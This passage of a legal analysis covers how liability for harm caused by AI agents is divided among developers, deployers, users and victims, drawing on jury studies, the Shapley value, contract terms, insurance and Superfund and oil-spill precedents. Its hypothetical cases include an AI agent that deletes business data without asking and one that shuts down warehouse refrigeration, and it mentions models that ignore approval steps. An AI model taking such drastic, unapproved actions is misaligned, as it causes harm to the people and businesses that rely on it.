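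One K.G.M. juror told reporters that Mark Zuckerberg's testimony had not sat well with the jury because he "changed it back and forth". Credibility is not a section 8 factor, but a witness who seems evasive may persuade jurors that the company knew more than it admits. On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial and rejected their argument that federal law shields platforms from such claims (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Both appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

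### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Verdict forms don't list machines, so real verdicts can't show how jurors would treat them. Nguyen and colleagues ran a mock-juror experiment to find out. Participants first learned that legal fault requires a lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeable harm. Each then judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

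They first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, then divided it again without the AI system, and finally once more after learning how the percentages affected the money.

Participants blamed the AI system more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. They did so in 40% of responses about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, compared with 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. One participant assigned 65% of the responsibility to the system that had deleted the data, because it hadn't asked anyone first.

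Whether this blame later went to the wrong party depends on where it should have gone. Three participants began with the same division of fault over the leaked manuscript:

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second phase, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
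| Second phase, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, as an employer takes over an employee's. Participant A gave the deployer the whole share, but Participant B moved eight points to the victim and the user. The earlier figure of 73% (71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI) comes from this measure.

The proportional measure assumes only that the AI's share should disappear and the others should grow in proportion. Dividing 10, 40 and 35 by 0.85 gives about 12, 47 and 41, so participant B passes. Participant C fails both tests, since the deployer's share fell even though there was one fewer party to share the blame. This measure gives the lower figure of 27% (26 of 95 responses). The researchers left out two responses that had assigned all responsibility to the AI, because the other shares were zero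 and could not be scaled up.

The absolute measure is the better guide to what the law should be if the AI's share reflects a failure of the product. But participants who called the AI careless may have meant several things, and some of that blame may belong to a user who gave it a reckless task. The proportional measure is the safer way to estimate whether jurors are doing something odd. On a $100,000 loss, participant C's change would cut what the victim can claim from $90,000 to $75,000 under any of the payment rules.

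The participants were better at ranking the parties by fault than at deciding how much their shares should differ. Each participant judged whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to prevent it. When a participant's answers implied that one party was more blameworthy than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When the answers were identical for two parties, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. Randomly shuffling each participant's shares would have produced 58% and 27%, respectively. These results give some reason to trust a jury's finding that the deployer was more responsible than the developer, but much less reason to trust its choice of 40% rather than 30%.

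The third phase tested whether participants would change their percentages to get a particular outcome. Some were told about a rule under which the payment changes sharply at a threshold, such as one that makes a deployer who is 51% responsible liable for all the damages, or one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50% responsible. A calculator showed them how the payment changed as they typed. Only ten responses crossed a threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the rules made a finding on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

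Participants who moved a share across the 50% threshold did not mention the money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the case description contained no such promise. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which preserved the victim's claim, and called it "a small adjustment". A judge reading these explanations would have no reason to suspect that the money had influenced the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% in states where doing so ends the claim. That study compared different states, so other differences between them might explain the result.

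The experiment's main limitation for the AI supply chain is that it treated the developer and the deployer as one party, so it can't show whether jurors would move the AI's share to the company that trained the model or to the one that built the product. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The experiment also had no group that divided the fault a second time while still able to blame the AI, so some of the movement may have come from participants simply reconsidering. The test of the harshest rule, under which any fault ends the victim's claim, was weak because only 23% of the relevant responses started close enough to that cutoff.

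### Dividing the loss by cause

The Shapley value, an economic method from cooperative game theory, would replace the jury's impression with a calculation. It was meant for sharing a gain that several people had produced together, but Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use it to assess each wrongdoer's causal contribution to a loss.

Let *n* be the number of parties, and let *v*(*S*) be the damage that would have happened if only the parties in group *S* had been careless. Party *i*'s share is

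φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parties in it. In words, imagine the careless acts being added one at a time, in every possible order. Each party's share is the average amount of damage that its own act adds.

In a variation on the refrigeration case, the $800 million loss requires the model's flaw and a lapse by either the deployer or the user. These three acts can be arranged in six orders, and in each order one act completes the conditions for the loss.

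| Order | Act that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | Deployer |
| Developer, user, deployer | User |
| Deployer, developer, user | Developer |
| Deployer, user, developer | Developer |
| User, developer, deployer | Developer |
| User, deployer, developer | Developer |

The developer completes the harm in four of the six possible orders, so it bears two thirds of the damages, or $533 million. The deployer and the user each bear one sixth, or $133 million. If the jury's percentages for the three companies were scaled up to cover the same $800 million, the developer would bear $200 million, the deployer $400 million and the user $200 million. The developer bears more than twice as much under the calculation because the harm required its flaw but only one of the other two lapses.

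The method also avoids the but-for test's mistake with the merging fires, because it gives both the deployer and the user a share even though either lapse alone would have been enough to cause the damage. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the Shapley value gives wrongdoers the right incentives to take care, essentially because the victim is still fully compensated.

Weights can bring fault into the calculation. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a weighted Shapley value matches the American Law Institute's two steps, which divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. The match is exact if the loss would not have happened without all three failures. In that case, each company would bear a third of the damages without weights. Weights of 20, 40 and 20 give $200 million, $400 million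 and $200 million, the same amounts as the jury's percentages.

This method breaks down when one party's lapse can substitute for another's. The weights make a more blameworthy party likely to come later in the order, and a deployer that comes after both the developer and the user adds nothing because the harm is already complete. With the same weights, the developer would bear $467 million, the user $200 million and the deployer $133 million, even though the deployer is twice as blameworthy as the user.

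*How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2024) calls a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. If a company can object to paying more than the damage its own care would have prevented, the deployer and the user can each object to paying anything here, and the only acceptable judgment puts all $800 million on the developer. A court could reasonably prefer the Shapley result, but it would have to justify that choice on grounds other than the mathematics.

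Other causal measures give different percentages. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when one rock would have been enough to break it. Each child is responsible to degree one half, because one other thing, the other child's throw, would have to change before that child's throw made the difference. On this measure the developer's degree is 1 and the deployer's and user's are one half each. Scaled to total 100%, that is $400 million for the developer and $200 million each for the deployer and the user.

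The number of parties also affects the shares. If a separate fine-tuner had contributed an equally necessary part of the model's flaw, it and the developer would bear $333 million each. Together they would owe $667 million instead of $533 million, although the flaw and the accident would be the same.

All these calculations also need a value of *v* for every possible group of parties, which means eight values for three parties and 1,024 for ten. Each value is a claim about what would have happened if certain companies had been careful, and the people best placed to make that claim are employees of those companies. Deciding what a careful company would have done is also a judgement about fault, so the calculation can't replace that judgement. The Shapley value seems most useful in contribution claims between the companies, where each side has engineers who can test the other's assumptions,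 though a jury would still have to decide which assumptions to believe.

### The records behind the percentages

Whether a jury weighs section 8 factors or an expert computes causal shares, the evidence comes largely from the companies whose shares are in dispute. In the refrigeration case, the main records would be these:

| Question | Records needed | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer know? | Safety tests, internal reports of similar failures, warnings to customers | Developer |
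| Would a properly tested model have acted differently? | The exact model version and its settings, for reruns | Developer, or whoever kept a copy of an open-weight model |
| Who gave the agent its powers? | Standing instructions, permission settings and their change history | Deployer |
| What did the agent do, and when? | Prompts, outputs and commands sent to the cooling system | Deployer, and the developer or host if the model ran through an API |
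| What did the user ask for? | The warehouse manager's instructions and staff messages | User |
| Who ignored the alarms, and how much stock was still sound? | Alarm and temperature records | User and claimants |

No single party has everything needed for a rerun, and the patients have none of it. A rerun is also impossible if the developer has retired the model or the deployer has overwritten its instructions. Companies should therefore preserve the model and the instructions as soon as they learn of a serious accident, even if they normally delete logs after a few weeks to protect privacy.

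Lawsuits against Tesla show how much such records can matter. The headings of the pretrial opinion in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* list disputes over expert evidence on where Autopilot should operate, how the car monitored the driver, and whether Tesla had warned and trained its customers. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, considers it important that the jury saw internal Tesla evidence and could weigh how the company had marketed Autopilot. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family in another Florida case asked the court for case-ending sanctions, alleging that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over impact-test records.

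Courts have some tools against a party that withholds or destroys evidence. In US federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. If it was merely careless with its logs, the judge can order only lesser measures to cure the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in the cases it covers. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. But a presumption of defect only helps to establish liability. The court still wouldn't know whether the missing logs would have moved the developer's share from 20% to 25% or to 60%.

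## Contracts, insurance and parties that cannot pay

After a jury sets the percentages, contracts between the companies can still change who pays. The deployer probably accepted the developer's standard terms when it opened its account. A liability cap in those terms limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity requires one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

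### What the developers' terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's Services Agreement, in its May 2025 version, are alike in structure and differ in detail.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most that either side can owe the other | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
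| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or data, or to prohibited uses | Those related to its applications or content, or to use in breach of the agreement |

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exceptions to OpenAI's cap from the version dated January 2026.

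If the refrigeration deployer paid the developer $2 million in the year before the shutdown, that is normally the most it could recover under OpenAI's or Anthropic's contract, even if a flaw in the model ruined its business. Both contracts also exclude lost profits. OpenAI's customers can escape the cap by proving gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than ordinary negligence. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits, which for American customers means California law. In 2007 the California Supreme Court refused to let a city rely on a release from liability for gross negligence after a girl drowned at its summer camp. It is less clear whether a cap agreed between two businesses would fail on the same ground.

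The indemnities matter more after a large accident because they are uncapped. Neither developer promises to cover a claim by a patient hurt by spoiled medicine. The deployer, however, would have to defend OpenAI against the patient's suit and pay the damages, because the refrigeration agent is plainly one of the "Customer Applications" in OpenAI's agreement. The deployer's indemnity to Anthropic is narrower, but the deployer's standing instructions count as inputs, and Anthropic could argue that any suit over the shutdown relates to them. This indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, and the two sides would argue over whether carelessness counts as a violation.

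Many courts require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. With such wording, an indemnity can protect even a contractor accused of gross negligence, as a federal judge ruled after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. If the refrigeration deployer had enough money and its indemnity of the developer were enforced, it would pay $480 million, covering its own 40% share and the developer's 20%. Colorado bans such indemnities in discrimination cases, and some AI liability bills would void them more widely.

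The terms may also affect the percentages of fault that a jury assigns. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make whoever uses its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and for "providing oversight appropriate to the task". A developer's lawyers would show the jury such a clause as evidence that the missing approval step was someone else's responsibility. The clause would be weaker evidence if the developer knew that its model ignored approval steps.

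### People who never signed

None of these terms bind the patients, who never accepted them. The cap and the indemnity only affect how the companies settle up afterwards.

The food companies signed storage contracts with the warehouse company, and American commercial law lets a warehouse use such contracts to limit its liability for lost or damaged goods. A food company with $10 million of spoiled stock might recover only a fraction from the warehouse. It has no contract with the developer or the deployer, and so has not agreed to limit their liability, which gives it a strong reason to pursue them instead.

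People who are not bound by a company's contracts may still be unable to recover damages from it. Airline passengers sued the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike for negligence after its faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed more than eight million Windows computers and their flights were delayed or cancelled. CrowdStrike's contracts with airlines did not bind the passengers, but a federal judge dismissed the suit because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal in May without a written explanation (Fifth Circuit, 2026). In January, another judge had let passengers pursue some claims against Delta Air Lines, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026). No comparable statute protects a company whose AI agent spoils medicine.

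### Delta's attempt to get round a cap

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and puts its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the companies' contract caps CrowdStrike's liability in the "single-digit-millions", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Roughly $490 million therefore depends on whether the cap holds.

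A claimant facing a contractual cap on damages looks for claims outside the contract. In its complaint against CrowdStrike, Delta Air Lines (2024) alleged breach of contract, computer trespass, fraud, a product defect and gross negligence. In May 2025 a Georgia state judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let the gross negligence and computer trespass claims proceed. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it out without a staged release, and that Delta had opted out of automatic updates. The judge dismissed the part of the fraud claim based on statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product defect claim.

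The surviving claims in Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike are the ones most likely to defeat a liability cap. Georgia courts generally won't let a contract excuse gross negligence, and TechTarget reported that proof of it would override the limit in Delta's contract. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* nevertheless interprets the judge's order as a sign that the cap will hold. The judge did reject Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, which bars tort claims for what are really contract losses, and noted that two "sophisticated business entities" could have agreed otherwise. However, the order concerned only Delta's allegations, which had to meet a lenient Georgia standard.

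No court has yet decided whether the cap applies. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still exchanging evidence. A decision on the cap will matter to AI developers, who can also replace the model behind an API for every customer at once. A developer that does this without testing or a staged release would face allegations much like Delta's.

### A breach that passed through several companies

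The litigation over MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, involves longer chains of contracts. In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p exploited an unknown flaw in the program and stole files from more than 2,700 organisations, with data on over 90 million people. One of those organisations, Pension Benefit Information, searched death records for pension funds and insurers. A pensioner whose details were stolen from it had dealt only with the pension fund. The fund had a contract with Pension Benefit Information, which used Progress's software.

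Victims sued companies at every level, blaming Progress for the flaw and its customers for failing to protect the data or choose their suppliers carefully. In October 2023 a panel of federal judges sent the cases to one court in Massachusetts. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in December 2024 that most of the claimants had suffered enough harm to sue. In July 2025 she dismissed some claims in a set of test cases and let others continue, including claims against Progress.

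The sums so far are small for each victim. Nuance, a medical-software company that used MOVEit, agreed in 2025 to pay $8.5 million over the data of about 1.2 million people, or roughly $7 each. Progress had disclosed $15 million of cyber insurance, about 16 cents for every person affected. By the end of 2025, no jury had divided the blame between Progress and its customers. A flaw in a widely used AI model could produce the same pattern, with thousands of deployers each facing claims from their own customers and all trying to recover their losses from one developer.

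### Why a company with little to lose takes too little care

Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause have weak incentives to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell named the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose an approval step would cost the refrigeration deployer $3 million and remove a 1% chance of the accident. The accident does $800 million of recoverable damage, so the step would prevent $8 million in expected damage. The deployer's 40% share would be $320 million, so a deployer with enough money would save $3.2 million in expected liability and would pay for the step. The actual deployer has only $100 million to lose, so the step would save it just $1 million, and it skips the step.

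Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe $480 million, so removing the 1% chance of the loss would save it an expected $4.8 million. This exceeds the approval step's $3 million cost, so the developer could pay for the step itself, require it as a condition of access, or refuse to supply a deployer without insurance. Under several liability, the developer would owe only $160 million, and the step would save it an expected $1.6 million. The two companies together would save only $2.6 million, which is less than the step costs. Thinly funded deployers therefore weaken the incentive to take precautions most in states with several liability.

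An indemnity can make the shortfall worse. Under several liability, the developer pays the victims $160 million and then claims that sum back from the deployer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer may rank equally with the victims, who are owed $320 million. The deployer's $100 million is then split two to one, and the victims receive $67 million, which is $33 million less than they would have received without the indemnity. Federal bankruptcy law protects victims better under joint liability, because a company that is liable for the same debt generally cannot collect until the victims have been paid in full.

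### Insurance in 2026

Insurance could solve much of this problem. A deployer with enough cover could pay its whole share, and an insurer that charged less for agents with approval steps would give deployers a reason to add them. But insurers have been moving away from offering such cover.

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they are liable for injuries or damaged property. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, whose policy forms much of the industry uses. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusions are optional, so cover varies by policy. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for directors' liability and professional liability policies, which applies to almost any use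 of AI.

An insurer would certainly invoke the Verisk exclusion in the refrigeration case, since the agent runs on a model that generates text and commands. The warehouse company's general liability policy probably would not cover its customers' stock anyway, because such policies usually exclude property in the policyholder's care. Warehouses buy separate cover for that property, but it may also have an AI exclusion.

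Specialist cover exists, but in small amounts. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced policies of up to $50 million for AI agents. A $50 million policy would raise what the deployer can pay towards its $320 million share from $100 million to $150 million. Under several liability the extra money would go to the victims, and under joint liability it would reduce what the developer pays. Some policies might not cover the harm at all. The start-up Armilla launched cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It might not pay if an agent that always had a small chance of doing something drastic does it, because the agent might not have become any worse.

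Insurers fear one model failing across many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $50 million claim. It can expect ten claims a year, or $500 million. If the failures are independent, more than 20 claims would occur in a year less than once in 500 years, so a $1 billion reserve is nearly always enough. If all 1,000 run the same model and fail together, the expected cost is still $500 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $50 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses.

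The CrowdStrike outage was a mild example of such a failure. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. CrowdStrike's outage expenses, after insurance, came to about $196 million by April 2026, based on that quarter's report and the annual figures in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. Most of the loss stayed with customers, partly because of contracts like Delta's.

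### When a defendant cannot be found or reached

Lawyers call the share of a party that is bankrupt, gone or unidentified an orphan share. In the variant of the refrigeration case where an extortionist takes over the agent, the police may never identify the culprit. The court must then decide whether the jury can assign a percentage of fault to an absent person. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, only parties to the case and people released by a settlement can receive a share. Florida's Supreme Court allowed shares for people who were not parties in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), and a Texas statute lets a defendant designate an unknown criminal as a responsible party.

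States also disagree about whether to divide responsibility between a criminal who acted deliberately and a company that was careless. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75% of the responsibility for an assault outside a bar to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim. The bar therefore owed only 20% of the non-economic damages. Florida's Supreme Court refused such a reduction in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after a gunman shot a man in a shop's car park. It reasoned that a business shouldn't be able to reduce its liability because of the crime it had failed to guard against. The American Law Institute takes a similar view in section 14 of *Apportionment of Liability*. A party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must cover the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

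Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the extortionist and halves everyone else's share, including the claimants'. In every case, the deployer pays $100 million and the warehouse company pays $60 million.

| Treatment of the extortionist | Developer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed, several liability | $160 million | $320 million |
| Listed at 50%, several liability | $80 million | $240 million |
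| Listed at 50%, several liability, section 14 applies to all three companies | $480 million | $640 million |
| Listed at 50%, joint and several liability | $560 million | $720 million |

Listing the extortionist as a responsible party costs the victims $80 million under several liability. Under joint liability it gains them the same amount, because their own share of the blame falls to 10% and the developer has to cover the difference.

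An American court may have no power over a foreign developer that released open weights, even if the developer's identity is known. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a worker's claim against the British maker of the machine that injured him, because the company had not directed its business at the state. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download could make the same argument. Even if the victims won, a court in the developer's own country might refuse to enforce the judgment.

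Under several liability, a deployer might benefit from building on a model whose developer victims cannot recover damages from, since the jury could assign part of the blame to that developer. Product liability law limits that advantage. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that a strictly liable bicycle distributor could not reduce its share by blaming other companies in the same chain of distribution. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, victims of a product made outside the Union can claim against its importer.

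These rules help victims only if the companies a court can reach have money. The deployer and the warehouse company could pay $160 million between them, so if the refrigeration developer were beyond the court's power, the victims would receive at most that much, even under joint and several liability.

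## Superfund and oil spills as precedents

Environmental law has dealt with missing and bankrupt defendants for decades. A waste site may hold barrels from a hundred companies, many of which have closed by the time anybody tests the groundwater. In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund, to make the surviving companies pay for the cleanup. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Cases involving these two statutes show how judges divide a large bill among companies that worked together.

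### Who pays to clean up a waste site

Section 107 of CERCLA makes four classes of party liable:

1. the current owner or operator of the site
2. anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went in
3. anyone who "arranged for" the disposal of hazardous substances, typically the factory that produced them
4. any transporter that chose the site

Liability under Superfund doesn't depend on fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) explains that courts also treat it as retroactive, and as joint and several unless a party can separate its own contribution. A factory that sent its waste to a lawful dump in 1965 can owe the whole cost of cleaning up the dump today. A party can escape liability by proving that someone else was solely to blame, but only if it took due care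 and had no contract with that person. Under a similar rule for AI, the refrigeration developer could not blame the deployer, its own customer, but it could perhaps blame the extortionist.

A party that has paid more than its share can claim contribution under section 113(f), and the judge may divide the cost by whatever equitable factors seem appropriate. According to Taft's *Analyzing Contribution Claims Under § 113(f) of CERCLA*, a law firm's note, judges typically use six factors that Al Gore devised as a member of Congress. The factors are not in the statute, and most have a rough equivalent in an AI accident.

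| Gore factor | Rough equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Whether a party can distinguish its waste from the rest | Logs showing which model or component acted |
| Amount of waste | Number of harmful actions |
| Toxicity | How dangerous the model's abilities and permissions were |
| Involvement in producing, moving, storing or disposing of the waste | Role in training, fine-tuning, hosting or deployment |
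| Care taken | Tests, warnings and approval steps |
| Cooperation with officials | Prompt incident reports and preserved logs |

The last factor is unusual because it rewards what a company did after the harm. In AI cases, it could partly offset the problem that developers create evidence against themselves when they look hard for failures.

Appeals courts rarely change these allocations. In *Valbruna Slater Steel v. Joslyn Manufacturing* (2018), a federal judge in Indiana even assigned part of the cleanup cost to a company that had not polluted the site.

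### The path of an orphan share

Suppose a cleanup costs $10 million, and a fair division would put 60% on a bankrupt landfill operator, 30% on a chemical company and 10% on a paint shop. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can collect the full $10 million from the paint shop. When the paint shop claims contribution from the chemical company, the judge has to decide who bears the operator's $6 million. If the chemical company owes only its 30%, the paint shop bears $7 million. *Nonparties' Responsibility Under CERCLA* (1992) argues for the rule in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, which spreads the missing share over the solvent parties in proportion to their own shares. The chemical company would then pay $7.5 million and the paint shop $2.5 million.

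Settlements can upset this division. A company that has settled with the federal government or a state is protected from contribution claims over the matters it settled (Congressional Research Service, 2021). If the chemical company had settled for $3 million, the paint shop could owe the other $7 million alone.

If no solvent party remains, a federal trust fund can pay. Congress originally financed it with general revenue and taxes on industry. The industry taxes expired at the end of 1995 and Congress did not begin to restore them until 2021, so in the meantime general taxpayers paid for much of the work that those taxes were meant to cover.

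### How the railroads' share came to 9%

The public can also bear an orphan share when solvent companies remain, if those companies prove that the harm is divisible. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant began distributing farm chemicals in Arvin, California, in 1960 and expanded in 1975 onto a neighbouring plot owned by two railroads. Chemicals leaked into the soil and groundwater for years. Brown & Bryant was insolvent by 1989, and California and the EPA had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998. They sued the railroads and Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals.

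The trial judge found that the contamination was a single harm but a divisible one, and calculated the railroads' part from three figures.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Railroads' plot as a share of the site's area | 19% |
| Time the plot was in use, as a share of the business's life | 45% |
| Share of the contamination due to the two chemicals that mattered on that plot | 66% |
| The three figures multiplied together | About 6% |
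| The result, raised by half to allow for error | 9% |

An appeals court thought the evidence was too rough and held the railroads and Shell jointly liable for everything. The Supreme Court restored the 9%. It found the evidence for the two-thirds figure weaker than the rest but thought any mistake was harmless, because multiplying 19% of the land by 45% of the time already gives about 9%. On costs of $8 million, the railroads' share would be $720,000. The Court also held that Shell owed nothing, so the two governments could not collect the other 91% from anyone. The law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) called the decision a "stark shift" away from joint and several liability.

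The Court also corrected the trial judge for mentioning fairness. Divisibility depends on evidence of who caused what, and courts weigh equitable considerations such as the Gore factors only later, when the liable companies divide the costs among themselves.

### What a developer could count instead of land and years

A developer using *Burlington Northern* would need equivalents for area, time and volume. Several are easy to count. For example, developers already bill by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes.

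| Measure | Problem | Where it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A command to shut down a warehouse may take fewer tokens than a polite email | Harm that grows with the volume of text, such as mass-produced spam |
| Calls to the model | Most calls are harmless, and one can do all the damage | Many similar small harms, such as unfair loan rejections |
| Computing power | An expensive model may be safer than a cheap one | A rough guess at each model's share of the work, if logs are missing |
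| Revenue | It measures benefit, not the harm caused | Contribution claims, where fairness counts |

In a variation on the refrigeration case, the deployer uses models from two developers in different warehouses and loses its logs. If one developer's model ran 30% of the warehouses, a judge following *Burlington Northern* could increase that share by half to allow for error and hold the developer liable for 45% of the recoverable $640 million, or $288 million, and for none of the rest. Complete logs would make the estimate unnecessary, because they would show which model ran each spoiled warehouse.

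In the original case, a single model runs every warehouse, and the loss in each one required failures by the developer, the deployer and the user. Counting tokens can't separate those failures. Volume was a tolerable guide at Arvin because more spilled chemicals generally meant more polluted ground. Even in Superfund cases, judges and experts have increasingly considered how much each company's waste added to the cleanup cost, not just its volume.

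Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, objected that neither side had argued for the trial judge's formula, so the governments never had a chance to challenge it. She cited their complaint that the judge had not asked what the cleanup would have cost if the railroads' plot had been the only source of contamination. The Shapley value requires the same kind of figure for every group of parties, and it would be at least as hard to find for a model as for a plot of land.

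### Whether knowing about misuse should be enough

Shell shipped pesticide to Brown & Bryant in bulk and knew that deliveries often led to spills. The Supreme Court rejected the governments' argument that Shell had therefore "arranged for" disposal. It held that arranging for disposal requires intending it, and that Shell had intended to sell a useful product. Knowledge of the spills could be evidence of intent but was not enough alone. The Court also counted Shell's precautions in its favour, including safety manuals and discounts for distributors that improved their equipment.

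A developer that publishes safety guidance and learns that some customers ignore it would be in much the same position under a Superfund-style statute. But the Court was interpreting two words in a law that imposes liability without fault. In a negligence case, a developer's knowledge that customers keep giving its model dangerous permissions would be good evidence that the developer should have acted.

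Ginsburg thought the question close but would have held Shell liable, because Shell had done more than know about the spills. It had required bulk storage and specified the equipment for transferring the chemicals, which spilled at every delivery. The majority noted that Brown & Bryant had possession of the pesticide when it spilled. Ginsburg replied that liability shouldn't depend on a shipping term that the seller could easily change. AI developers' standard contracts contain a similar term, which makes the customer responsible for what an agent does.

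Her test seems the better one for AI. Every large developer knows that some customers misuse its models, so a test based on knowledge alone would make it liable for all misuse. There is a good case for making a developer pay if it also runs the model on its own servers, designs how the model calls outside tools and can suspend customers, because it then has control as well as knowledge. The case is weaker if the developer published the model's weights and cannot intervene.

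### How a judge divided the blame for an oil spill

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP held the main lease on the well and directed the work. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. Maritime cases don't need a jury, so Judge Carl Barbier divided the fault himself and explained his reasons, which juries don't do. His *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

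The central mistake was misreading a pressure test, which was supposed to show whether the well was sealed before the crew removed the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil. BP's supervisor on the rig, Don Vidrine, passed the test although its readings conflicted, and later told investigators that they had looked "squirrely". An engineer in BP's Houston office told him by phone that the test could not count as a success. They still had about 36 minutes to stop the work, but Vidrine ordered it to continue, and the engineer did not pursue the matter.

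Barbier defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care the circumstances required. He found that both men's conduct met this definition and was also reckless, because the danger was enormous and repeating the test would have cost very little. As an alternative ground, he held that a series of ordinary careless acts could add up to gross negligence. He listed eight such acts by BP and thought profit had driven three of them. A deployer that skipped several cheap checks on its refrigeration agent could face the same argument even if no single omission was extreme.

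Transocean's crew made more mistakes than the company's 30% share might suggest. They misread the same test, missed a warning in the pressure readings, reacted too late and sent the escaping gas the wrong way. The company had also maintained the rig's emergency valve badly. Barbier gave Transocean the smaller share because BP had contributed to most of these failures and had more time to think. BP had created the danger, while Transocean's crew mostly failed to stop it in a fast-moving crisis. By this reasoning, the refrigeration deployer, which had time to think when it decided to leave out the approval step, should bear more of the blame than warehouse staff who misread an alarm at night.

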